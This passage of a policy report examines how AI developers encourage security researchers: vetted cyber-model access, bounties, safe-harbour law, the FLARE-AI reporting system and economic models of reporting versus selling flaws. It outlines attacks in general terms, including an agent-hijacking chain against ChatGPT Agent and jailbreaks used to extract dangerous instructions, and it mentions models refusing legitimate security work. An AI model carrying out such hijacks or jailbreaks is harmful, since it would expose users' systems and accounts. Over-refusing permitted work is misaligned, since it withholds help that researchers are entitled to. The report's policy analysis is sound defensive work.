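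A contract could prevent some disputes of this kind, because the two sides can agree on limits beforehand and work together. But nothing suggests that Cathedral would have sold its findings to criminals without its OpenAI partnership. The firm already did cyber work for the US military and government.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version with OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new flaws. CAISI's team at first thought OpenAI's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. After more analysis, the team combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer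 systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in.

Many programmes pay only for a demonstrated impact, so a bounty hunter might have given up when the flaws looked harmless. CAISI's staff could continue because their pay did not depend on the outcome. Their work may well have prevented an attack, but it did not divert anyone from malicious hacking.

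### Credits and grants

OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program funds research on topics such as prompt injection and automated defence. In its first two years, OpenAI reviewed more than 1,000 applications and funded 28 projects, an acceptance rate below 3%. It then added smaller grants of credits for using its models, so that researchers could try out ideas quickly. In February 2026, it promised another $10 million in credits and sought teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure.

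OpenAI encourages researchers early in their careers to apply to its separate Researcher Access Program, especially those with little money or institutional support. Participants receive credits to study the risks, social effects and responsible use of AI. The credits make research cheaper but do not by themselves give access to a less restricted model, so they would not help someone whose main complaint is that the model refuses security work.

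OpenAI also offers direct help to the volunteers who maintain open-source software. More than 30 projects, including Python and cURL, have joined its Patch the Planet scheme, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A five-day trial found hundreds of issues, and the projects adopted dozens of fixes. A human security engineer checks each finding before a maintainer sees it, because small teams could otherwise be overwhelmed by AI-written reports. The trial shows that partners can fix flaws quickly, but not how many of those flaws an attacker would have found.

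### The argument for redirection

When an AI model refuses to help a skilled person test a system, that person can give up, find a way around the safeguards or turn to an illicit tool. The case for redirection is that lawful access to a capable model removes the reason for the last two. It also gives the person something to lose, because OpenAI knows who they are and can withdraw the access if they misuse it.

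OpenAI does not make this argument in full. Its stated aims are to help defenders work faster and to reduce the "friction" that safeguards cause for people acting in good faith. Security researchers complained of persistent refusals even from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model made for them. Their complaints give some support to the argument's first step, that safeguards frustrate legitimate users, but they don't show that frustrated users turn to jailbreaks or crime.

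The argument is most plausible for people who would break a company's rules to do otherwise lawful work. Suppose a consultant with permission to test a client's network jailbreaks a model because it refuses to help. If he publishes the jailbreak, criminals can use it too. Giving him authorized access could prevent this harm even if it deterred no attackers.

Vetted access may also make attackers easier to spot. Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who ask a model for help with building attacks, ten mean harm, or 1%. If 900 of the honest users move to vetted accounts, those ten make up 10% of the remaining 100. The developer can then apply stricter safeguards to unvetted users while hindering fewer honest ones. The benefit would shrink if many honest users could not get approval.

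### Whom vetting leaves out

One objection is that vetting favours established organisations. The first participants in OpenAI's expanded programme included Bank of America, BlackRock, Citi and Cisco, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that OpenAI announced partnerships with 16 major security vendors in August 2026. The following month, OpenAI promised Blue access at half price to every government body whose identity it could verify, whereas an individual has to apply and wait for a decision.

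OpenAI's main reply is a commitment of $1 billion over six months for defenders with few resources, including water utilities, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. This answers part of the objection, since a rural water company is not a privileged insider. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* notes that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* adds that OpenAI had not yet defined which independent open-source projects would qualify.

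Even a scheme that is generous to small organisations may miss the people it matters most to divert from crime. Critics worry about young, self-taught people without an employer, who may have the skill to attack and little to lose by it. Diversion schemes for young offenders seek out such people, but a vetting team has good reasons to be wary of them. A self-taught teenager has no professional record and no clients to authorise his tests. He can still ask for access to test his own computer, but he will struggle to show that he can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

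The only first-hand account here of an individual's rejection comes from a much more experienced person, a security researcher at a large company. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, he describes applying for access for personal research. He passed the identity check but then got messages from OpenAI that it could not verify him or that his account was ineligible. Anthropic's programme had approved him at once. He suspected a software fault, and he may have been right, so his experience is weak evidence about OpenAI's policy. It shows that a qualified person can be denied access when he applies without his employer, and he said that the support staff had no way to take the matter further.

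Safety and redirection are in tension, because a programme that admitted only people who would never misuse a model or bypass its safeguards, with or without access, would redirect nobody. To redirect anyone, it has to admit some people who would behave well with access but badly without it. An employer's reference or a clean record may suggest how applicants will behave once admitted, but neither reveals what they would do if refused.

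Developers could admit unproven people in stages. A newcomer might start with practice systems, move on to Blue after some useful reports and later apply for Red. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) already states the general principle that access should grow with trust and validation. The first step is difficult because a person without a job or published work has few ways to earn that trust.

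### The risk of leaked capability

A vetted user might misuse a model, lend their account to someone else or have the account stolen. In the Japanese version of its application form for companies, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, OpenAI says it expects its checks, combined with its other protections, to reduce the risk considerably but not to prevent all misuse.

Misuse of this access could do serious harm because the models are powerful. Using GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's staff found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give attackers more control than their accounts should allow. A criminal with a stolen Red account might find some of the same flaws before the developer fixed them. Hardware keys make accounts harder to steal, and monitoring may reveal suspicious use, but an approved user who decides to sell what he finds would still be hard to recognise.

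The number of people with indirect access is also growing. The June guide barred participants from building the model into services for their own customers. Two months later, OpenAI expanded a separate programme that lets approved security firms do this (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). By September, OpenAI's partners had announced more than 35 such products and services. These can help organisations that would never apply to OpenAI themselves, but they also make OpenAI more dependent on how carefully each partner supervises its customers.

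OpenAI replies that delay has risks too. It expects other companies to release models with similar abilities, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It wants defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers have such tools. This is a reasonable argument for giving defenders early access, but open-weight models would also limit what vetting can achieve in the long run, because someone who intends harm could download one without applying to OpenAI, or after being rejected.

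### What participants would otherwise have done

None of these programmes has published evidence about what its participants would have done without access. OpenAI has released figures on organisations admitted, grants awarded and requests completed, but these measure activity. Some partnerships have led to repairs, which supports the case for pre-emption. Neither the figures nor the repairs show whether anyone gave up an attack, an illicit tool or a sale to criminals.

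OpenAI could use its own records to investigate whether access changes people's behaviour. It could compare how often people tried to get around its safeguards before and after it admitted them, or compare applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. If the rejected applicants later made many more attempts, access probably changed some people's behaviour. The comparison would miss anyone who moved to another company's model or a downloaded one, and those could be the people whom rejection had pushed towards crime.

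## Legal protection and reporting routes for uninvited researchers

Anyone with an ordinary account can test a chatbot without joining a bounty or partnership programme. People who find weaknesses this way include researchers whom a vetted programme has rejected and users who come across a weakness by accident. Because they have no agreement with the developer, it could close their accounts or sue them for work it would pay a partner to do. Reporting a weakness also draws the developer's attention to the finder, whereas someone who exploits it quietly may stay anonymous. To remove this disadvantage, some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers, ban them or report them to the authorities if they test in good faith within stated rules.

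### The risks of testing without permission

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. It also allows civil lawsuits. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warns that a developer could use the Act to sue a researcher who accessed a model in an unintended way. It adds that applying the Act to attacks on AI models is legally complicated.

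A jailbreaker usually logs in to his own account and uses the same interface as everyone else. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they were entitled to obtain. A user who only breaks a chatbot's rules about what to ask therefore seems to face less legal risk than one who uses a prompt injection to open another customer's files.

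Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Getting around a lock wilfully for private financial gain can be a crime, so a researcher hoping for a bounty has reason to be careful. A 2023 petition sought an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who decides on exemptions, did not grant it in 2024, after the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201.

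That control rests largely on terms of service. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. A company can enforce its terms without going to court by closing an account, which a researcher may need for other work. The artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the paper, investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and Midjourney also bans the user's credit card and email address, which makes it hard to open a new account.

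Some outputs are illegal whatever the tester's purpose, and a company's permission does not change that. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material, which image generators can produce. Keeping it even as evidence may be a crime.

### Protection in national law

The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. It does not stop companies from suing researchers, and the department could withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

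The policy may also leave out much AI testing, because a model that gives racist answers does not obviously have a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy had reassured security researchers but did not necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne had pressed the department for guidance on AI.

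In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer to gain access that the user knows is unauthorised. The Act as passed contains no defence for good-faith security research, so researchers depend on the owner's permission. Some public bodies give that permission in advance. The Ministry of Defence offers a safe harbour, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*.

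European Union law leaves more to each country. Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right that bypasses a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires each member state to name a team to coordinate reports of weaknesses, and its non-binding preamble encourages guidelines against prosecuting researchers. Belgium went further in 2023 by protecting researchers who meet conditions such as prompt reporting. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document their adversarial testing, but it doesn't give outsiders a right to run their own tests.

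### What a safe harbour clause promises

Anthropic's public bounty rules of May 2026 contain a short safe harbour, in which the company promises not to take legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow its rules. They must not live in a country under US sanctions, demand payment as a condition of reporting, or exploit a flaw further than they need to prove it exists. They must also comply with all applicable laws. This condition weakens the protection, because a researcher who fears he has broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cannot be sure he has met it.

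Someone who emails Anthropic a jailbreak may not have even this protection, because the promise covers research that follows the bounty's rules, and those rules exclude jailbreaks.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies on its platform can adopt for systems they own or control. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith testers from terms of service that would interfere with their work. The company also agrees not to sue or report them, even if they bypass its technical safeguards. If someone else sues, it will confirm on request that they acted in good faith. The statement covers tests for any "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so it can cover a jailbreak that involves no conventional security flaw. A researcher who withholds findings until the company pays may lose the protection.

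HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterwards. But adopting the statement does not add any systems to a programme's scope.

Neither HackerOne's announcement nor CyberScoop's report names a company that has adopted the statement. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but the field for the AI statement is empty in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 rules. The empty field alone is weak evidence that Anthropic has not adopted the statement, but Anthropic's claim to sole judgement also conflicts with HackerOne's advice. Anthropic (2026) has closed an older disclosure programme that included HackerOne's safe harbour for conventional security research, and now directs people with reports to the bounty.

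That older safe harbour is the default for new programmes, but only 29% of the 590 programmes in pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) had it. Pwnkit, which makes an automated hacking tool, also searched the policies for keywords and found that 131 programmes banned automated testing and two expressly allowed it. Such bans could be a particular problem for AI researchers, who may need hundreds of attempts to show how often an attack works and could break the rules by automating them.

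Small differences in wording can matter too. IBM (2025) requires researchers to avoid harm to IBM as well as to individuals and the public, which might lead to arguments about whether bad publicity counts as harm. The project disclose.io publishes a free template, *Safe Harbor*, that protects people who break a programme's rules accidentally and in good faith.

A company's promise not to take legal action against researchers binds only that company. Prosecutors can bring a case without the company's consent, although they would struggle to prove unauthorised access if the company had authorised the test. Other companies can still sue. Cathedral Systems, for example, got into Anthropic through flaws in third-party business software, and a promise from Anthropic would not have stopped that software's maker from suing. GitHub reduces this risk by passing on the details of a report only after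 the other company promises not to take legal action against the researcher. It shares the researcher's name only with the researcher's written permission.

### The Longpre proposals

Longpre and colleagues want developers to offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, and a technical one, which is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. The technical one is needed because a company that never sues can still end a project by suspending an account. Both would cover tests of any behaviour that a model's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks. In return, researchers would follow testing and confidentiality rules like those security bounties already set.

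| | Anthropic's bounty rules | HackerOne's AI statement | Longpre and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Outside the bounty's scope | Can be covered | Covered |
| Who judges good faith | Anthropic | Company and researcher should agree | Not the company alone |
| Terms of service | No exemption stated | Limited exemption | Limited exemption |
| Suspended accounts | No promise | No explicit promise | Appeal and reinstatement |
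| Lawsuit by someone else | No promise of help | Company confirms good faith on request | Company makes good faith known |

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" suggests two ways to decide which researchers' accounts to protect from suspension. Universities, nonprofits or a public research body could approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys. The approving organisation would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan has acted as a similar intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Alternatively, a developer could let researchers appeal after a suspension, publish the criteria it uses and give reasons for each decision. Of the seven developers the paper examined, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed evidence of an appeals process.

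More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though they found its limits ambiguous. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Their brief draws on the 2024 review of seven developers, so it does not independently confirm that review's findings.

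*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and other researchers, calls for standard report forms, disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of AI flaws, and a system for sending reports to everyone affected. HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations consistent with its AI statement.

### Whether attackers could claim the same protection

Developers use their terms of service to act against malicious users, who might try to pose as researchers if a safe harbour existed. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, which a court could examine afterwards. Someone who stole customer data or never reported the flaw would not qualify.

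This reply is convincing for conventional break-ins but less so for jailbreaks, because the attacker may want the model's answer itself. He could extract instructions for a weapon, keep them and promptly report the method, and he would appear to have followed the usual reporting rules. Developers could reduce this risk by requiring prior approval for tests on the most dangerous subjects, or by having researchers use harmless substitute questions.

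Protecting researchers' accounts is harder, because a developer has to act quickly and often knows little about the user. Suppose a developer suspends 10,000 accounts for attempted jailbreaks, 100 of them belonging to researchers, and everyone appeals, claiming to be a researcher. If reviewers judge 95% of each group correctly, they will reinstate 95 researchers and 495 impostors. These figures are invented, but they show how a fairly accurate process could reinstate more impostors than researchers.

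The developer could accept appeals only from people who had reported a weakness before their suspension. This would exclude most attackers, because few would report a method they wanted to keep using. However, it would also exclude researchers suspended before they finished testing.

### Evidence that legal risk silences researchers

In most documented cases where developers acted against researchers, they restricted accounts rather than taking legal action. Longpre and colleagues report suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, but withhold most of the details to protect the people involved. Their main legal example from generative AI is OpenAI's claim that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT. OpenAI made that claim while defending itself against the newspaper's copyright lawsuit, so it is weak evidence of how the company would treat someone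 who reported a safety flaw.

The evidence that these risks silence people is weaker. Longpre et al. draw on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues to describe researchers who delayed publication, shared findings only with close contacts or chose less sensitive subjects. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some fear losing job opportunities at the companies they test. Longpre et al. acknowledge that their sample is skewed because it leaves out people too worried to do the research at all. The sample therefore cannot show how common the problem is and may miss those most affected.

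Social media research offers larger but less direct evidence. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 Ars Technica report that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them. This suggests that legal threats can stop research, but AI developers may not act as X has.

It is even less clear that legal risk leads people to publish anonymously. According to *FLARE-AI*, many jailbreaks appear on social media partly because researchers cannot easily find where to report them. Others may post them because they want an audience. A safe harbour would not change either group's behaviour much.

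If fear does keep honest researchers quiet, the main harm is that fewer flaws are fixed before attackers exploit them. A safe harbour is unlikely to divert a committed criminal, but it could matter more to someone undecided who sees that reporting a flaw might bring a lawsuit while selling it anonymously probably would not.

### Reporting a shared flaw once

The same jailbreak can work on several developers' models, so a researcher who tells only one developer may leave the others exposed. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors. In the 12 reporting systems it surveyed, forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels.

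The paper introduces a free, open-source reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, which its developers designed after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. She would report it as follows:

1. She states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system directs her to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report.
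2. She describes the flaw and names the affected models. The form has six compulsory fields and up to 30 in all, and it hides questions that do not apply.
3. The system produces a report in a standard format that each recipient's software can read. It suggests recipients based on the models she named, including the three developers, security coordinators and incident databases.
4. She chooses the recipients and the system sends them the report, or she downloads it and sends it herself. The system does not keep a central copy.

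A researcher would have to fill in at least 17 fields across the three developers' own security forms. Help with finding the right recipients may save more work than avoiding those forms, since a researcher might not think to contact a body such as CERT, which coordinates the response when a flaw affects several companies.

She would still need to choose the recipients carefully. Anthropic's bounty rules forbid researchers from disclosing a flaw to a third party without Anthropic's written permission. Anthropic also promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws to other companies, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* encourages researchers to work with other AI organisations. The cautious course would be to send each developer a report about its own model and wait before informing a public database. Sending details of an unfixed flaw to many recipients also increases the risk of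 a leak.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped develop FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations involved have agreed to connect their systems to it. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws, which led to improvements in the form. The developers have not yet measured whether the system produces more reports or faster fixes. It also cannot make a company accept a report. The researcher in the example could warn OpenAI and Anthropic at once and still have no claim to a reward under either company's public bounty, since neither covers jailbreaks.

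## Economic models of reporting, selling and attacking

A person who finds a weakness can report it, sell it, use it in an attack or do nothing. Economists compare what each choice is worth to the finder, counting reputation and the risk of prison as well as money.

### One finder's choice

To the finder, reporting a weakness is worth

aB + R

where a is the chance that the company accepts the report, B is the reward and R is the value of the credit. Selling the weakness or attacking with it is worth

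P − qF − M

where P is the price or loot, q is the chance of punishment, F is what the punishment would cost the finder, and M is the moral cost, meaning the sum it would take to overcome the finder's reluctance. If the finder must choose between the two, reporting is the better choice only when the reward exceeds

(P − qF − M − R) / a

Suppose a finder could sell a weakness for $20,000. He sees a 10% chance of a punishment that would cost him $50,000, and his moral objection to selling is equivalent to losing $3,000, so selling is worth $12,000 to him. He values the credit for reporting at $3,000, whether or not the company accepts the report, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that it will. A $10,000 reward makes reporting worth $8,000, so he sells. He would report if the reward were above $18,000. The table compares him with three other finders, and all the numbers are invented.

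| Finder | Value of selling or attacking | Reward needed to change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The undecided finder | $12,000 | Over $18,000 |
| A criminal who expects $500,000 in loot, has no scruples and cannot take public credit | $495,000 | Over $990,000 |
| An honest researcher whose moral cost is $50,000 | −$35,000 | None, because she would never sell |
| An undecided finder whose weakness is out of scope | $12,000 | No reward is enough, because a is zero |

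Only the first finder is a realistic target for a higher reward. Paying the criminal $990,000 could cost the company more than the attack would. The honest researcher may need a reward to make the work worth her time, but paying her does not divert an attacker.

The company could also persuade the undecided finder to report without raising the reward. If he expected a 95% chance of acceptance, reporting would be worth $12,500 to him with the same $10,000 reward. Clear rules and reliable triage can therefore have the same effect as a much larger reward.

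The formula does not hold when a finder can both report a weakness and sell it. The finder then collects both the reward and the sale price, so raising the reward gives them no reason to forgo the sale. Fixing the weakness quickly is more useful than raising the reward because it makes the weakness worthless to buyers.

### A race between ethical and malicious hackers

Rewards also affect how hard people search for weaknesses. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) models the search as a race between ethical and malicious hackers. The software company first chooses a release date and its rewards. The hackers then decide how much effort to put in, and only the first to find a flaw gains from it. Malicious hackers look only for severe flaws, expert ethical hackers mostly do the same, and less skilled ethical hackers look for minor ones.

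In the model, every hacker is permanently either ethical or malicious. A higher reward makes ethical hackers search harder, so they are more likely to find a severe flaw first, but it never persuades malicious hackers to change sides. The model therefore describes how rewards can pre-empt attacks, but not how they might divert attackers into reporting flaws.

For a severe flaw, the company's most profitable reward is

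½ [L + (cₑ/cₘ)W − R] − ½ cₑ(m + n)(m + n − 1) / (mK)

Here L is the company's loss from an attack, W is the attacker's expected loot and R is the value of the credit. There are n expert ethical hackers and m malicious ones, and cₑ and cₘ measure how costly searching is for each group. K is the chance that a severe flaw remains in the software at release.

If searching costs ethical hackers and attackers the same, an extra $1,000 that attackers can earn from a flaw raises the company's most profitable reward by only $500, so attackers become more likely to find the flaw first. An extra $1,000 worth of credit for ethical hackers lets the company cut the reward by $500 and still leaves them with $500 more in total.

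Gal-Or and colleagues also consider what happens when AI tools make searching cheaper. If the tools help both sides equally, the race speeds up but otherwise doesn't change. If they help attackers more, the company has to offer a larger bounty, and at some point offering one is no longer worthwhile.

In the model, a bounty always raises the company's profit within the range where it is workable. This result follows largely from the assumptions that the company can set the reward at zero and spends nothing on sorting invalid reports.

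The model also bears on how many people a private programme should invite. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in an earlier version of *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, give this formula for the best number of expert ethical hackers:

n = ¼ [√(9m² − 10m + 1) − (m − 1)]

In the model, a company that expects ten attackers should invite about five experts, and one that expects 100 should invite about 50. Inviting more people reduces each hacker's chance of winning, so each searches less. However, the derivation does not account for the company lowering its reward as the group grows, which would make each extra invitation cheaper. The formula is therefore weak support for keeping a private programme small.

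The 2024 version also concludes that a company with a bounty will release its software earlier and with more flaws. Longer testing removes flaws but delays sales. With a bounty, the company will sometimes pay a reward for a remaining flaw instead of suffering an attack. Remaining flaws therefore cost it less, and it gains less from each extra week of testing.

By 2026 the researchers had narrowed this claim. In their model, a bounty still leads to an earlier release, but they say this applies in practice only if the company can check reports and safely install fixes without a backlog. They recommend using a bounty in addition to thorough internal testing. The result gives a reason to worry that bounties lead companies to test less before release, but it is theoretical and does not show that any company has done so.

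### Hackers who can change sides

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (Zhou and Hui, 2026) allows for hackers who misuse a flaw instead of reporting it. In its model, a company and a population of hackers search for a single flaw, and the hackers differ in how much they could gain by misusing it. Each searcher's chance of finding the flaw first depends on their share of the total effort, and it is possible that nobody finds it. A hacker who finds it reports it if the reward is at least as large as the gain from misuse.

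The reward divides the hackers into three groups:

- **Cooperative** hackers would gain too little from misuse to search without a reward, but they search and report when there is one.
- **Coopetitive** hackers would attack if there were no reward but report when there is one. The word combines "cooperative" and "competitive".
- **Competitive** hackers attack either way because they expect to gain more than the reward.

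Coopetitive hackers are the ones a bounty can divert from attacking. If one of them could make $40,000 from an attack that would cost the company $100,000, any reward between those amounts would leave both the hacker and the company better off.

A company may refuse to pay enough to divert an attacker, even when the attacker's price is well below the damage, because it has to offer the same reward to everyone. Suppose the company has a 30% chance of suffering an attack that would do $100,000 in damage, for an expected loss of $30,000. A $40,000 reward would win over the would-be attacker, but it might also attract so many harmless hackers that one of them is almost certain to claim it. The company would then be paying about $40,000 to avoid an expected loss of $30,000.

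A larger crowd of harmless hackers can lead a company to stop using rewards to divert attackers. Zhou and Hui find that when would-be attackers need a high reward to report flaws and the company is poor at finding flaws itself, it should at first respond to a growing crowd by cutting its reward and relying on the crowd to find flaws before attackers do. A company can keep rewards high for skilled hackers by paying according to demonstrated skill. Apple, for example, pays at most half the maximum reward for a report that contains a basic demonstration instead of a working attack.

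In the model, the bounty always makes misuse less likely, but it can make the remaining attackers try harder. The company searches less because hackers now do some of the work and some former attackers have become harmless. A committed attacker therefore faces more competition from other hackers but less from the company. He may search harder than he did before the bounty if the reward attracts few new hackers, but he will usually search less if it attracts many.

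In the model by Gal-Or and colleagues, by contrast, attackers search equally hard whatever the reward. In a variant in their 2024 version, a higher reward makes attackers search less. In Zhou and Hui's model, the company can cut back its own searching after release, and this encourages attackers. Neither version by Gal-Or and colleagues allows that cutback. A company can therefore avoid some of this side effect by keeping up its own search.

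Zhou and Hui argue that bounties remain useful even when a company has AI tools that are very good at finding flaws. The company needs hackers' labour less, but it can still gain by diverting people who would otherwise attack.

### When a safe harbour backfires

Zhou and Hui then add legal risk to the model. A safe harbour removes that risk for people who report, which encourages them to search. If attackers still face the risk, the safe harbour can also save the company money, because a smaller reward is enough to persuade someone to report rather than attack.

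These benefits depend on whether the promise also protects attackers. If it makes probing safer for everyone, attackers search harder too, and the company can end up worse off than it would be without the promise. The main exception is a company that is poor at finding flaws itself, because it gains so much from the extra help.

Zhang, Demirezen and Kumar (2024) reach a more favourable conclusion in *How to Make My Bug Bounty Cost-Effective?*, finding that stronger legal protection does not necessarily raise the reward or the total cost of a programme. Zhou and Hui object that earlier models of safe harbours, including this one, leave out the effect on attackers.

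The result is a reason to design a safe harbour carefully rather than abandon it. Zhou and Hui recommend stating clearly what disqualifies a tester, as Meta does, or protecting only testers who identify themselves. Amazon, for example, asks participants to include their account details in their test traffic. An attacker must then either probe without identification, which Amazon can block, or create a fake account that may leave evidence. AI developers may find it easier than most companies to identify testers, because people usually need an account to use their models at length.

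The model includes only the company's gains and losses from a safe harbour. A safe harbour that slightly reduces a company's profit could still benefit the public, since honest researchers face less risk. More generally, Zhou and Hui find that companies tend to offer smaller rewards than is best for society, because they ignore some of the benefits to others.

### Whether defenders can outbid attackers

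If companies pay too little, a government could pay instead. In a speech at the Black Hat security conference in 2014, Dan Geer proposed that the United States buy zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker and without a fix. Geer was the security chief of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, but was speaking for himself. According to CIO (2014), he wanted the government to pay ten times the going rate and then publish the flaws, so that attackers could no longer rely on them. He argued that this would cost less than the damage from attacks.

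A government can take account of harm to everyone, so it could justify paying more than a company would. But as Geer recognised, his plan works only if flaws are scarce. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and attackers know five of them. If the government buys 15 at random, it removes an average of 3.75 of the attackers' five. If the program has 2,000 flaws and attackers still know five, the same 15 purchases remove an average of only about 0.04 of the attackers' flaws.

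Lawfare's *Reflections on DefCon and Black Hat* questions whether flaws are as rare as Geer hoped and adds that Russian and Chinese holders of flaws would probably not sell them to the United States. The second objection is less damaging than it looks, because the government does not need to buy a flaw from the attacker who holds it if it can buy the same flaw from someone else. This again depends on scarcity, since two people are more likely to find the same flaw when flaws are few.

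Katie Moussouris, then HackerOne's chief policy officer, questioned the strategy of outbidding attackers in HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* (2015). She had worked with Michael Siegel and James Houghton of MIT and Ryan Ellis of Harvard on a system dynamics model of the zero-day market, which simulates how stocks grow and shrink over time. The most important stock was the attackers' stockpile of unfixed flaws, which shrinks when defenders find and fix the same flaws.

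The researchers found that paying more people to look for flaws helped, especially with new software that few outsiders had examined. For mature software, better tools for finding flaws reduced the attackers' stockpile more efficiently.

Moussouris also argued that there is a limit to how much defenders can pay. If companies openly paid six-figure sums for individual flaws, skilled developers and testers could earn more by selling a few flaws a year than from their salaries, and might resign to hunt for flaws, leaving nobody to fix them. The high prices that attackers pay do not have this effect because their market is secretive. Sellers cannot talk about their work, and some refuse to sell to certain buyers at any price.

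Her concern about resignations is plausible, but rewards can apparently go higher than she expected before this becomes a problem. Google now offers $101,010 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code in its search service, and Apple offers up to $1 million, according to Zhou and Hui. OpenAI's top security reward is $100,000 before bonuses. These offers have not obviously led large numbers of engineers to quit, perhaps because so few flaws qualify for them.

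There is some evidence that bounties discourage insiders, though the effect is milder than the mass resignation Moussouris feared. *Strategic Interaction Between Crowd and In-house Contributions* examines the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely used open-source software. It compares changes in contributions after the bounty began with changes where the bounty did not apply. In-house contributors did less work on finding bugs once outsiders could earn rewards for it. This suggests that a company should watch for a decline in its own testing when it starts paying outsiders.

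HackerOne's post omits the model's equations and numerical results, so it is hard to judge how much better tools are than bounties. Facebook, which pays bounties and would benefit from lower prices, funded the research. HackerOne, however, earns money from bounty programmes, so it had little commercial reason to point out their limits.

### Which assumptions hold for AI

The models fit prompt injections better than jailbreaks. Both game-theoretic models assume that only the first finder gains from a weakness. Gal-Or and colleagues justify this by noting that an attack often alerts the company, which then fixes the flaw so other attackers can't use it. That could happen with a prompt injection that steals people's files. Someone who quietly uses a jailbreak to get forbidden answers may not alert anyone, so other people can keep using the same method.

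A jailbreak is also easy to copy, since it may be just a piece of text. Its finder can use it, sell it to several people and then report it for a reward. Because the finder can do all three, raising the reward may bring in the report without preventing any misuse that happens before the fix.

Geer's plan would work badly for ordinary jailbreaks, because they are so easy to reword that a buyer could spend a fortune and still be offered more. Universal jailbreaks are probably much rarer, so paying well for them makes more sense. Moussouris's case for tools may apply to both kinds, because a program that generates and tests variants could help a developer block a whole family of jailbreaks at once.

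The market for jailbreaks also appears to be thinner than the market for zero-days. 0DIN, a lawful buyer, pays only $500 to $1,000 for most jailbreaks. If criminals pay similar amounts, a developer could easily outbid them. But a thin market means that few finders had a criminal buyer, so outbidding criminals would divert few people from selling to them.

Public credit could be a cheap way to attract any jailbreakers who publish their methods to gain an audience. Confidentiality rules such as Anthropic's remove that credit, so the developer may have to pay more. In the invented example at the start of this section, the undecided finder would report for just over $18,000 if he also received credit worth $3,000, but would want more than $24,000 without it.

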